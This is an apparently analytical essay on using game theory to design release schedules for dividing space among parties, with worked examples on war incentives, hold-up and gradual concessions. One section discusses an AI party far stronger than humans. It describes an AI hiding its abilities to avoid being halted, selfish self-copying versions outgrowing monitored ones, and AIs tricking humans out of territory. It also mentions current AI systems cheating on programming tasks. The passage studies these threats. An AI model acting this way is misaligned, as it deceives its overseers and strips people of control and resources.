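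The economists Alexander Salter and Peter Leeson are more optimistic. Salter and Leeson (2014), in *Celestial Anarchy*, argue that people can uphold property rights in space without any government, as long as they expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose honest trade earns each of two partners A per round. One who cheats earns a larger amount C once and then nothing, because the other never cooperates again. If δ is the value today of one unit due in the next round, honesty pays when

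A/(1 − δ) ≥ C,

or equivalently when δ ≥ (C − A)/C. With more than two traders, the victim can also warn the others, so a cheat loses future business with all of them.

Salter and Leeson's main evidence comes from international trade, which has never had a world government to enforce its contracts. Medieval merchants set up courts whose only real sanction was that other merchants would refuse to deal with anyone who ignored a ruling. Historians dispute how independent these courts were. The well-documented fair court at St Ives in England, for instance, sat under the authority of a local abbot. The modern evidence is stronger. At least 90% of international commercial contracts provide for private arbitration, and the International Chamber of Commerce, the largest arbitration body, estimates that parties comply voluntarily with 90% of its decisions. Since 1958 a treaty has committed many governments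 to enforce arbitration decisions, but Salter and Leeson reply that no higher authority enforces the treaty.

They say they can think of no feature of space that would make this reasoning irrelevant there. That may be true for companies mining asteroids, but the parties to a division of the universe would deal with one another less often. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a partner who trades annually will stay honest unless cheating brings in more than 101 times the profit from one round. The limit falls to 1.6 times with a century between rounds, and to barely more than one with a millennium. The model also assumes that dealings could always continue, but the number of tranches is finite.

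Merchants and the parties to a division of space differ even more in how they can exclude a cheat. Merchants, like Schelling's donors, can do it just by refusing to deal with the cheat, and they can keep trading with each other. But refusing to deal with a party doesn't stop it from sending a probe into the remainder.

The parties could bring the two cases closer together by attaching to each tranche something that only the other parties can provide, such as energy from the Sun's collectors to launch the settlers, or the scientific discoveries of every other colony. A violator might still seize the stars, but it would lose these benefits, so W would stay below V even if the guards failed. This would work best early on, since a party with mature technology and its own galaxy might need very little from the others.

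## Preventing released tranches from shifting the balance of power

A party can use the energy and materials in a released tranche to build more probes and weapons, so a reward for good behaviour may equip it to take the rest of the remainder by force. That raises the party's W towards V. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, describe a similar danger between states, where expanding one's territory now may raise the risk of conflict later.

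Suppose two parties, A and B, have agreed to split the remainder equally, and no custodian can stop them from fighting over it. A war would destroy 20% of the remainder and give the rest to the winner. Each party's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If A's chance is p, attacking is worth 0.8p of the remainder to A, and keeping the agreement is worth 0.5. A therefore gains by attacking once p exceeds 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens when A is more than five-thirds as strong as B.

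Now suppose they begin as equals, but A makes better use of what it receives and gains 10% on B with every release.

| Releases so far | A's strength relative to B's | A's chance of winning | Share of the remainder A can expect from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 57.1% | 45.7% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 61.7% | 49.4% |
| 6 | 1.77 | 63.9% | 51.1% |

Attacking becomes worthwhile for A after the sixth release. The shrinking remainder doesn't change this, because it reduces the prize and A's promised half in the same proportion.

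The parties can still avoid war. After the sixth release, A would settle for just over 51% of what is left. B would keep almost 49%, but would get only 29% on average by fighting. Because war is wasteful, some peaceful division is always better for both parties. But A could ask for more after every later release, and B knows this from the start.

### Shifts too large to bargain away

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why parties may fight even when both know a settlement would be better. A party that is about to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

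In Powell's model, two parties divide benefits that arrive at a rate of one unit per period. Let T be the present value of all these benefits, M_A and M_B what each party could secure by fighting, and δ the value today of one unit due next period. If A is the rising party, the most it can credibly offer B is everything in the current period plus whatever A could not secure by force afterwards. That comes to 1 + δ(T − M_A(next)), which equals T − δM_A(next). B will fight if it could secure more than this by force now, so peace fails when

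M_B(now) + δM_A(next) > T.

In other words, what B could win by fighting now and what A could win by fighting next period add up to more than there is to divide. For very patient parties, this happens when A's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d) in one period, where d is the fraction that fighting destroys. If d is 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

Suppose releasing a small but militarily decisive tranche would raise A's chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%. A would then insist on at least 64% of the remainder, leaving B at most 36%. B could expect 40% by fighting before the release, so it would attack first.

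A 10% gain in relative strength raises A's chance of winning by at most 2.4 points, so no single release in the original example would provoke B to attack. But a very patient B would look beyond the next release. After 24 releases, A's chance of winning would be about 91%, and B could count on no more than 27% of whatever was left. If nearly all of the remainder were still unreleased by then, B would have done better to attack at the start. Small releases are therefore safe only if they do not add up to a large shift in power while most of the prize is still unreleased.

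A first-strike advantage has the same effect, because a party that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the example, neither party could safely wait if attacking first instead of second raised its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. The advantage could easily be that large for empty territory that is hard to retake once settled.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Very patient parties may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. At least one of them will prefer war if their combined spending on deterrence takes up a larger share of their resources than fighting would destroy. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the unending cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. A long release schedule has the same drawback, since the parties must keep guarding the remainder until the schedule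 ends.

Leaders may also gain from a war that would be bad for their party as a whole. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and A's leaders have an even chance of keeping power in peacetime and get nothing if they lose it. If war is worth 40% of the remainder to each party, B would concede at most 60% to avoid it. That concession is worth only 30% to A's leaders, because they have an even chance of losing power. If victory would make their position completely secure, attacking is worth 40% to them.

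### Why small concessions can keep the peace

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies territory that states value for its own sake and that also helps them fight. In each period, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each held in the previous period. Fearon proves that if territory is finely divisible, the odds change smoothly with the amount held, and neither state likes risk for its own sake, then war never occurs, even though each concession leads to another demand. The proposer can always find a demand small enough that its rival would rather yield than fight.

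A party can still lose everything this way. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, as with A and B, the proposer takes an extra c(1 − δ)² of the territory each period, where c is its rival's cost of war. Suppose that cost is 20% of the value of all the territory. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each annual demand would take about 0.2% of the territory, and a state that began with half would lose it all in roughly 250 years. If the demands came a century apart, it would lose everything after four of them.

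Whether the concessions stop before then depends on how much extra territory improves a state's chance of winning. If an extra 1% of the territory adds less than one percentage point to that chance, which Fearon calls defence dominance, the two sides tend to settle at a stable division, close to even if they are patient. If it adds more, which he calls offence dominance, the state that starts out larger gradually eliminates the smaller one, or nearly does. Both results hold for a wide range of bargaining procedures, as long as either side can fight instead of accepting a deal.

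Settled galaxies could be almost impregnable, as Millidge argues, without defence being dominant in this sense, because a slight lead might still decide who gets the empty ones. Sandberg finds that the best-resourced group wins a race for unclaimed space, which implies an extreme form of offence dominance. After a single release, A would have 52% of the combined strength. If that made A almost certain to win the race, A would gain by attacking immediately.

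Gradual concessions also fail if gaining a small piece of territory sharply improves a side's odds of winning a war. Fearon gives the example of a river that protects both sides until one of them crosses it. The side that wants more territory cannot credibly promise to stop at the far bank, so its rival may fight to keep it from crossing. A tranche containing the best launch sites for reaching the remainder could have the same effect, which is a reason to keep those sites under joint control.

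In Fearon's model, very patient states may fight over a jump of any size, because the one-off loss from war is negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell finds that if war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, the jump usually has to be large to cause war, again 25 points when the fraction is 20%. But a small jump can be enough if the dissatisfied side also makes all the offers, because its rival then gets none of the savings from peace to offset the loss.

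Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, explain why a weaker party should transfer resources gradually to keep the peace. A single large transfer usually leaves the aggressor with as much reason to attack as before, whereas attacking during a continuous stream would forfeit the later transfers. If both sides value resources linearly, a suitable stream can keep the peace even though each transfer strengthens the aggressor. In one example, the aggressor could initially win one unit per period by force, and the transfers needed to prevent an attack rise to about 1.6 units and then level off.

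The arrangement can break down if the parties have diminishing returns. Schwarz and Sonin give an example in which war would always bring the aggressor two units more per period than it currently receives, so its demands never level off. Each loss hurts the weaker side more than the last, and no peaceful agreement holds. Diminishing returns make parties reluctant to gamble on a war for everything, but they can also make a party fight early to avoid gradually losing what it has.

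An aggressor can also divide its threat into small pieces. In the eighteenth century, the French diplomat Chevalier d'Eon threatened to reveal secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Full publication would have ruined d'Eon too, so the threat was not believable until d'Eon published a few short extracts in a pamphlet. France then granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England. Schwarz and Sonin show that a party that can repeatedly take small risks of war can extract payments even if war would harm both sides. A party might do this by sending occasional probes towards the remainder. An assessor who estimated G only from what those probes could seize would miss the concessions they might extract.

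### Changing what each release provides

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models a rising state that can give up some of its future strength. If states can trade military capabilities separately from the benefits in dispute, war never occurs in the model, however large the coming shift in power. States have made such trades. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited five navies and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community later put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, so that Germany's economy could grow without alarming France.

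A designer could release the least militarily useful resources first, or release territory with limits on the launchers its owner may build there. Distant galaxies would be candidates for early release because they could not contribute to a fight near the Sun for millions of years, but they would also be the hardest places to inspect.

Separating benefits from power may be difficult, because the same starlight can run a habitat or a laser weapon. Chadefaux finds that when the benefits are a source of power, war becomes possible again if the parties differ in patience. An impatient rising party will not give up enough today to compensate a patient rival for its future losses. An elected government and a long-lived AI system could easily differ this much in patience.

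The table shows how various changes would affect the original example.

| Change | Chance of winning above which A attacks | Release after which A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 6th |
| Tranches half the size | 62.5% | 11th |
| Full-size tranches that add half as much to A's lead | 62.5% | 11th |
| Twice as long between releases, with A's lead still growing | 62.5% | 3rd |
| Longer waits in which B closes half of A's lead | 62.5% | Never |
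| A receives 60% of the remainder | 75% | 12th |
| Fighting destroys 40% of the remainder | 83.3% | 17th |
| Fighting destroys at least half | None | Never |

Halving the tranches postpones the attack, but it also halves the territory delivered in each release. By the eleventh release, the parties would have received only as much territory as five and a half original tranches. Choosing less militarily useful resources postpones the attack by the same number of releases while still delivering eleven full tranches.

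Waiting longer between releases helps only if B can use the time to catch up. If B closes half of A's lead in that time, A's advantage levels off at about 1.22 to 1, giving A a 55% chance of winning. If A's lead instead keeps compounding during the wait, A gains 21% per release and attacks after the third.

Promising A 60% of the remainder makes A more patient, but it leaves B with 40%, which is what B could expect from fighting at the outset, so B would accept no less. The calculation also assumes that A's larger share does not make it grow faster. The parties could instead keep the totals equal but give B more of the early tranches and A more of the later ones. That would keep their strengths closer while most of the remainder was still at stake, and A would have more to lose by attacking. But A would have to trust that its larger tranches would eventually arrive.

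If war would destroy half the remainder, even certain victory would bring A no more than its promised half. Threats to destroy contested stars could make war this destructive, but the parties would lose far more if deterrence failed.

### A party far stronger than the rest

These adjustments would do little to restrain an AI party that was already far stronger than everyone else. If it had ten times their combined strength, it would have a 91% chance of winning and would want at least 73% of the remainder in return for peace. If its technology also reduced the destruction from 20% to 1%, it would want 90%.

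Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion about humans and AI in general. Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without an agreement, which for humans could be less than they had before AI existed. This is a reply to some economists and heads of AI companies, who hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other and so both keep benefiting.

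In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about humans gives up resources only because it depends on human help or because humans could damage it. If it could produce 95% as much without humans and would lose another 3% in a conflict, it would concede at most 8% of the resources. Both kinds of leverage disappear if the AI becomes fully independent and the damage humans can do becomes negligible beside its output. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that growing capability will have these effects. Without leverage, humans' welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. The withheld remainder would give humans leverage only as long as they could keep the AI out of it.

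The timing of an agreement therefore matters. Mohseni models a period in which humans can still halt the transition to more capable AI. They will halt it if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even if some other division would make both sides better off than halting. An AI that could bind itself to such a division would solve this problem. But the AI might later outwit whoever enforces the commitment, so the commitment is most likely to hold if humans set it up while they still have leverage. For a division of space, the guards and terms would need to be in place before any AI party becomes more powerful than the others.

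Human parties would also have to act together. If an AI can get what it needs from any of several similar groups, competition drives each group's reward down to what that group would get without a deal. Governments would face this competition if several of them could each admit an AI to the remainder.

They also could not rely on a rule that stops releases once an AI becomes too strong. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI may hide its abilities, whether or not it shares their goals. A strength ratio based on its test results could then be far too low.

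An AI party's behaviour might also change as it copies and modifies itself. Suppose a well-behaved version leaves 10% of its resources to humans, a selfish version keeps everything, and versions with more resources spread faster. The selfish version will outgrow the well-behaved one unless monitors remove at least 10% of its resources on average, for example by catching a fifth of offenders and confiscating half of what they have. If the monitors are copies of the AI, detection gets worse as the selfish version spreads.

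An even more pessimistic sceptic about cosmic property points to the Spanish, who took the gold of the rich but militarily weaker Aztecs. Even an AI that nominally respected human contracts might trick people into signing away their territory. Powerful AIs might also recognise one another's claims to avoid war but ignore human ones. A division of space could then be self-enforcing among the AIs and give humans nothing.

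Several people have replied that property norms may survive. One argued that an AI might follow its developer's written rules, which could include obeying the law and deferring to a corporate board. On this view, the people in charge would benefit from the existing economic order and have little time to replace it. Critics answered that current AI systems already cheat on programming tasks despite such rules, and that a developer could change the rules. Another respondent imagined the people in control of an obedient AI dividing its power among themselves, perhaps in proportion to their shares in the company, but thought it more than 90% likely that a superintelligence, if one arrived, would not care about property rights. A third noted that property norms on Earth may have arisen because people wanted to escape constant conflict. That motive is much weaker for a party that expects to win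 every conflict easily.

The first two replies depend on the AI being obedient, which would make it a tool of the human parties rather than their rival. Mohseni makes the related point that laws can still bind after humans have lost their leverage only if another AI that cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, enforces them.

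## Setting the size and number of tranches

Even if the parties stay equally strong and the custodian keeps everyone out of the remainder, the threat of losing a future share ends once the custodian has released the last tranche. A party that anticipates this may cheat earlier.

### The last-tranche problem

Suppose two parties each receive 5 units from each of ten tranches. They do not discount the future, and they notice any breach immediately. After each release, either party can seize a fifth of what the other holds. A breach ends all further releases, and if both parties seize at the same time, their seizures cancel out.

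After n releases each party holds 5n units, so a lone violator gains n. Comparing that gain with the violator's share of all the remaining tranches suggests that both parties will comply through the eighth release, when a violator would gain 8 units and forfeit 10. Violating would be worthwhile only after the ninth release, when a violator would gain 9 units and forfeit 5.

This comparison is too optimistic because it counts tranches that will never arrive, as backward induction, which works out behaviour from the last step to the first, shows. Both parties strike after the tenth release, since they have nothing more to expect, and they also strike after the ninth. A party deciding what to do after the eighth can therefore count on only one more tranche before the agreement collapses. That tranche is worth 5 units, which is less than the 8 the party would give up by not striking.

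| Releases so far | Gain from a breach | All tranches still to come | Tranches the party can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning rules out compliance after the seventh and sixth releases. After the fifth, the gain equals the next tranche, and a party that complies when indifferent will wait for it. The agreement therefore breaks down after the sixth release. Each party ends up with 30 units instead of 50, and 40% of the stock stays withheld.

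Even this requires each party to be certain, after the fifth release, that the other will comply, because a party that complies while the other strikes loses a fifth of its holdings. If both have slight doubts, cooperation breaks down after the fifth release. If each is only 75% sure that the other will comply, it breaks down after the fourth.

The assumption that a breach ends releases for everyone does not affect the temptation to strike first. It does give the victim more reason to strike back than if it could go on collecting its tranches.

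Cutting the stock into smaller pieces, as Schelling's donors did with their million dollars, makes things worse here. With equal tranches, the agreement breaks down at the first release whose number exceeds one divided by the fraction a violator can seize. If a violator can seize a fifth, that is the sixth release, however many tranches the designer planned. A hundred tranches of half a unit would deliver only 3 units to each party before the agreement collapsed, whereas five tranches of 10 units would deliver all 50.

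Whether small steps help depends largely on whether a violator can also seize holdings from earlier steps. Schelling's donors do not face this risk because neither can recover money that the other has already given away.

### How instalments can replace a contract

Economists have worked out the case in which only the latest instalment is at risk. This case arises from hold-up, in which one party takes the benefit of what another has already invested without giving the promised return. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) consider a seller who spends k on an investment worth u(k) to a buyer. Both can see what the seller has done, but neither can prove it in court, and the seller cannot stop the buyer from using it. If the seller does all the work first, the buyer has no reason to pay, so a seller who expects this does not invest.

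Pitchford and Snyder then let the pair proceed in rounds. In each round, the seller invests a little more, and the buyer inspects the work and pays for it. The relationship then ends for some outside reason with probability θ; otherwise, another round begins. If either side fails to do its part, both stop for good. Neither discounts the future.

Let kₜ be the seller's total investment after round t, and let φ(k) = u(k) − k be the surplus it creates. On reaching round t, the pair can expect a final surplus of

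Sₜ = θφ(kₜ) + θ(1 − θ)φ(kₜ₊₁) + θ(1 − θ)²φ(kₜ₊₂) + …

Each term is the surplus at a possible stopping point multiplied by the chance of stopping there. In the most productive equilibrium, the buyer pays exactly what each instalment cost the seller. The buyer then receives the whole surplus and so has as much as possible to lose by cheating. The buyer pays for round t as long as

Sₜ − φ(kₜ) ≥ kₜ − kₜ₋₁.

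The left-hand side is the extra surplus the buyer can expect from continuing, and the right-hand side is the price of the latest instalment, which a cheating buyer would keep. This is the compliance condition with certain detection, with V − W as the expected extra surplus and G as the unpaid price.

There can therefore be no known last instalment. The buyer would refuse to pay for it, so the seller would not provide it. The instalment before it would then be the last, and the same argument would remove each earlier one in turn. This collapse is more complete than the one in the ten-tranche example because every instalment costs the seller something, and the seller will not provide one without expecting payment. The custodian in the example loses nothing by handing over the sixth tranche, and the parties are glad to have it even though a breach will follow.

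The instalments must also shrink as the total approaches its upper limit. The buyer then has less to lose by ending the relationship, so the seller can't safely leave as much unpaid at any one time.

Pitchford and Snyder work through an example in which u(k) = 2√k and the chance of a breakdown is 10% per round. The ideal investment is 1, which creates a surplus of 1. The largest instalments that satisfy the buyer's condition follow the rule

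2√kₜ = 0.9 + kₜ₋₁/0.9.

Starting from zero, the first five rounds go as follows.

| Round | New investment | Total investment | Surplus if the relationship ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70% of the ideal |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 91% |

In the first row, the condition is only just met. The pair can expect a surplus of 0.90 at the outset, but would have 0.70 if they stopped after one round. The difference of 0.20 equals the buyer's first instalment, so the buyer has just enough reason to pay it. A larger first instalment would tempt the buyer to walk away.

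If the relationship lasts, total investment rises towards 0.81, where the surplus is 99% of the ideal. The relationship has only a 66% chance of reaching the fifth round, but an early end does little harm because the first units of investment are the most valuable.

The arrangement depends on the continuing possibility of another round, not on the random breakdowns. In this example the expected surplus is 1 − θ, so lowering θ, the chance of breakdown, from 10% to 1% would raise the surplus from 90% of the ideal to 99%. The first units of investment must also return enough benefit. If each returned 1.2 units of benefit per unit of cost, the result would apply only to breakdown chances below one in six.

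Public bodies in the United States use a similar arrangement for construction. Under "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contracts, the client can stop after any stage if the work is poor. Pitchford and Snyder cite examples including passenger rail in Atlanta and affordable housing in Baltimore. But those clients can also go to court.

### From instalments to stars

In a division of space, releasing a tranche corresponds to the seller's investment, and good conduct until the next release corresponds to the buyer's payment. The withheld space is finite, but it need not run out at a known date, because the custodian can keep dividing what remains into smaller tranches.

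Suppose a breach gains a party only the equivalent of its latest tranche. If the custodian releases half the stock, then half of what remains, and so on, the tranches to come always add up to the latest one. A patient party that is sure of being caught therefore has just enough reason to comply after every release. If the others would detect and answer a breach only half the time, each tranche would have to be at least two-thirds the size of the one before, so the first could be no more than a third of the total. In general, the ratio of each tranche to the one before must be at least 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that the others detect and answer a breach.

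Delay between releases further raises the minimum size of each tranche relative to the last. With certain detection and a century between releases, each tranche must be at least 55% as large as the last for a party that discounts at 0.1% a year. At 1% a year, each would have to be 35% larger than the last, which no finite stock could supply indefinitely, so the releases would have to come closer together.

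Halving also soon makes the tranches trivially small. With Sandberg's figure of 10^22 stars, the 73rd tranche would contain about one star. The custodian could then release planets and later asteroids, but eventually a release would be worth less than the resources needed to make it.

Pitchford and Snyder warn that any fixed cost per round, such as the cost of inspection, destroys their equilibrium. The gains from continuing eventually fall below that cost, so there is a last worthwhile round, and the agreement unravels backward from it. Releasing a tranche in space would involve sending messages, checking conduct and moving guards, so some fixed cost seems unavoidable.

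### When small gains are not worth taking

Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, object that an endless series of payments is impractical and never quite delivers the whole good. They get a finite series to work by assuming instead that a player breaks the agreement only if the gain exceeds some threshold. People might ignore smaller gains because they dislike breaking promises, fear embarrassment or hope for future dealings. Only one player needs such a threshold, provided that player makes the last move.

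The last step can then be small enough for that player to complete it honestly. This gives the other player a reason to complete the step before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the agreement holds from the start. Using the same benefit function of 2√k, Martin and Schlag set a target investment of 1 and a threshold of 1% of the total surplus. Equal instalments would take 50 rounds. Making each instalment as large as the later ones allow cuts this to 18. Their rule gives a first instalment of about 0.23, followed by 0.16 and 0.11, tapering to 0.02 at the end. They call this "reverse gradualism", though they also give a three-player example in which contributions do not always shrink.

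One suggestion is to make the last item handed over worth little to the giver but essential to the recipient. Someone selling a bicycle by post, for instance, could send everything except the joint that attaches the handlebars, and send that once the buyer has paid in full. The custodian could likewise hold back the codes that make its guards leave a released star system. This would work for an obligation that a party can meet once, such as dismantling a launcher. It would not secure lasting good conduct, because a party that had received its codes could then attack a neighbour.

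Experiments suggest that people tolerate small losses for the sake of cooperation. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting alone. When the number of rounds is known, backward induction implies that selfish players will never cooperate. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, summarise earlier experiments with ten rounds. Even after playing several such games against different opponents, most people cooperated early on, but cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

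Friedman and Oprea ran their own experiment, pairing students for 60 seconds at a time. When the students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median pair cooperated about 90% of the time in most versions of the game. Dividing the minute into eight rounds reduced cooperation to less than half that level, and allowing only a single decision almost eliminated it. In further sessions with one set of payoffs, cooperation stayed low with two or four rounds, but with sixty it was almost as high as when students could switch at any moment.

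Their explanation builds on work by the economist Roy Radner. In those further sessions, each player earned 10 points per round for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 18 for defecting alone, and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who stays loyal until the other defects earns only 12 points less in total than one who defects just before the other does. That averages 1.2 points per round over ten rounds and 0.2 over sixty. A player who defects much too early loses 6 points for every round of cooperation given up. A player who can react quickly therefore risks little by cooperating for longer.

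How far cooperation unravels also depends on the stakes. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) find in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the details of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, an effect that backward induction does not predict. They say the evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience is inconclusive.

A designer should be cautious about relying on this tolerance. The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment were playing for cents, and in the continuous game a defector usually gained less than one cent before the other player responded. One per cent of a galaxy is still about a billion stars. An AI party trained to take every available gain might have no such tolerance, and if every party were like that, cooperation over a finite series of tranches would unravel.

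### When earlier holdings are also at risk

In both the instalment models and these experiments, a party that cheats gains only from the current round. The buyer, for example, cannot take back last year's payments. In a division of space, however, a party that has behaved well for a thousand years can still attack a neighbour and seize territory that the custodian released at the beginning. Each release therefore increases the amount at risk and reduces what the custodian still withholds.

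In the ten-tranche example, the designer can fix this by enlarging the last tranche. Just before that release, a violator could seize a fifth of what the other party already holds, so the last tranche must be worth at least that much, which is a sixth of the total, or 8.3 of each party's 50 units. The other nine tranches could be 4.6 units each, but any sizes would work, because at every earlier point there is less to seize and more still to come.

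That solution requires the parties to believe from the start that the large final tranche will be released. If each tranche is instead a fifth larger than the one before, the next release alone always outweighs the gain from a breach, so a party only needs to trust that the next tranche will be released. With ten tranches, the sizes would rise from 1.9 units to 9.9.

Endlessly shrinking tranches cannot prevent a breach here, because as the custodian releases a finite stock, what is left must eventually be worth less than a fifth of what the other party holds. Keeping the number of tranches secret would not help much either, since everyone can see roughly how much remains.

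The table compares five schedules, still assuming that a violator can seize a fifth of all the other party's holdings.

| How the custodian divides each party's 50 units | Releases before breakdown | Units each party receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 equal tranches | 5 | 50 |
| 10 equal tranches | 6 | 30 |
| 100 equal tranches | 6 | 3 |
| 10 tranches, each half the size of the one before | 2 | 37.5 |
| 10 tranches, each a fifth larger than the one before | 10 | 50 |

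If a violator could seize only a fifth of the latest tranche, all five schedules would deliver the full 50 units. The designer therefore has to estimate how vulnerable old holdings will be before choosing a schedule.

Equal tranches are safe if holdings become harder to seize as they grow, so that the total a violator could take never exceeds the next tranche. With ten tranches, a violator must be unable to take more than a ninth of the other party's holdings after the ninth release. Defence dominance could achieve this if the parties had time to fortify each tranche before receiving the next.

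Shrinking tranches need stronger protection, because the amount at risk must eventually fall almost to nothing. They give the parties most of the resources early, which suits impatient parties, and parties with diminishing returns get most of the benefit even if the agreement later fails. But the early releases also give the parties most of the military power, so the custodian must guard what is left against parties that already hold far more.

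When old holdings remain vulnerable, growing tranches keep the incentive strong for longest. They require patient parties and a custodian that can protect the largest tranche at the end, when the parties are strongest. With a century between releases and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, each tranche would need to be 22% larger than the one before, instead of 20% without discounting. At 1% a year, it would need to be 54% larger. Instalments also grow in some models of staged finance, because the investor builds up collateral along the way.

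In a small experiment, shifting stakes to a later round mostly postponed defection until there was more to gain. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 students play a series of two-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new partner. The total stakes were fixed, but the split between the rounds varied. When all the stakes were in the first round, 13% of choices in that round were cooperative. When 90% of the stakes were in the second round, 78% of first-round choices were cooperative, but only 8% of second-round choices were.

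Players' joint earnings were highest when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, partly because a modest first round helped them learn whom to trust. The experiment had only two rounds, so it cannot show how quickly the value of each round should grow in a long series, but it suggests that a designer should not leave nearly everything to the end.

### Testing the published schedules

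The 10% timetable reported in *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* has equal tranches, which become weaker incentives as the waits between them lengthen. Suppose release depends on conduct, and the designer wants each tranche to be worth 5 units, on the day of the previous release, to a party that discounts at 0.1% a year. After a wait of 100 years, the tranche must contain 5.5 units. After a further 900 years it must contain 12.3, and after another 9,000 years about 40,000. If releases were always a century apart, 5.5 units would be enough every time.

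The critic's own proposal is to release space in shells 1,000 light-years thick, so each tranche is larger than the last. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first, and the third has nineteen times. But the percentage growth slows, and the hundredth shell is only about 2% larger than the ninety-ninth. If stars had the same density everywhere and a violator could seize a fifth of all earlier holdings, two patient parties sharing each shell equally would break the agreement after the sixteenth. By then they would have settled everything within 16,000 light-years, but nearly all of the reachable universe would still be unreleased. Thicker outer shells would solve this, provided each contained at least a fifth as many stars as everything inside it.

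The tenfold steps that a reader of Forethought's essay suggested pass this test easily, because each step adds nine times what a party already holds. But with steps that large, a party that put its new resources to use slightly sooner than its rivals could briefly be several times stronger than they were, the kind of sudden shift that Powell associates with war. Growth of 20% or 30% per release would keep the incentive without such a jump. Starting from a single star, tranches that grew by a fifth each time would take about 269 releases to cover 10^22 stars, or nearly 27,000 years at one release per century.

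All of these schedules end, and by then the parties' holdings must be safe without any further reward for good behaviour. Forethought suggests that its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has carried the settled galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A release schedule could also end safely at that point, since the parties could no longer attack one another. But the same expansion would carry away any galaxies still in the remainder, so the custodian would have to admit settlers to the last tranche long before then. Between that last release and the galaxies' separation, the parties would need defences or guards that did not depend on withholding anything.

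## Exchanging concessions that cannot be taken back

Each party might also receive a tranche for making a particular concession, such as dismantling some of its launchers, admitting inspectors or renouncing a claim, once the others have confirmed that it did so. Every party then gives up something that it may be unable to get back if the others stop making concessions, whereas in Pitchford and Snyder's instalment model only the seller makes an investment that it cannot recover.

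Some concessions are harder to take back than others. Inspectors who have mapped a launch site will remember where everything is. A party can replace a dismantled launcher, but only slowly and perhaps in full view of the others. It can reassert a renounced claim the next day, unless someone else has settled the territory by then.

### Why permanent steps have to be gradual

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two parties that each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. A party's payoff falls when it raises its own level and grows when the other party does the same. In disarmament, for example, each party would like to keep its launchers while the other disarms. Both gain if they raise their levels together, up to a point called full cooperation.

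Irreversibility helps because neither party can take back a concession it has made. But it also removes the usual penalty for cheating, since the victim cannot take back its own concessions and can only refuse to make more. The parties therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold. As with Pitchford and Snyder's instalments, there can be no last step. If cooperation starts at all, it keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches. Lockwood and Thomas suggest that Schelling may have been the first to see that irreversibility leads to gradualism.

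Let cₜ be the level that both parties have reached in period t, and let π be a party's payoff, which depends first on its own level and then on the other's. As before, δ is the value today of one unit due next period. A party that skips its step stays at cₜ₋₁ while the other moves up to cₜ, and neither moves again. It takes the step if

π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

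This is the compliance condition when detection is certain. A party that skips a step keeps what it would have given up then, but loses the net value of all the later steps.

In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a party's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Suppose the level is the share of its launchers that a party has dismantled, so full cooperation is 1. A party then loses little by dismantling its first launchers, but by dismantling the last ones it loses almost as much as the other side gains.

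On the best path, a party's loss from each step equals the present value to it of the other's next step. At cooperation level c, the loss from a small step is about c times the step's size, so the next step has to be about c/δ times as large. The steps can shrink while c is below δ, but above δ each would have to be larger than the last, which would carry the parties past full disarmament, where both would lose. Cooperation therefore approaches δ and goes no further. If δ is 0.8, the parties dismantle 40% of their launchers in the first period, 10% in the second and about 6% in the third, and the total approaches 80%.

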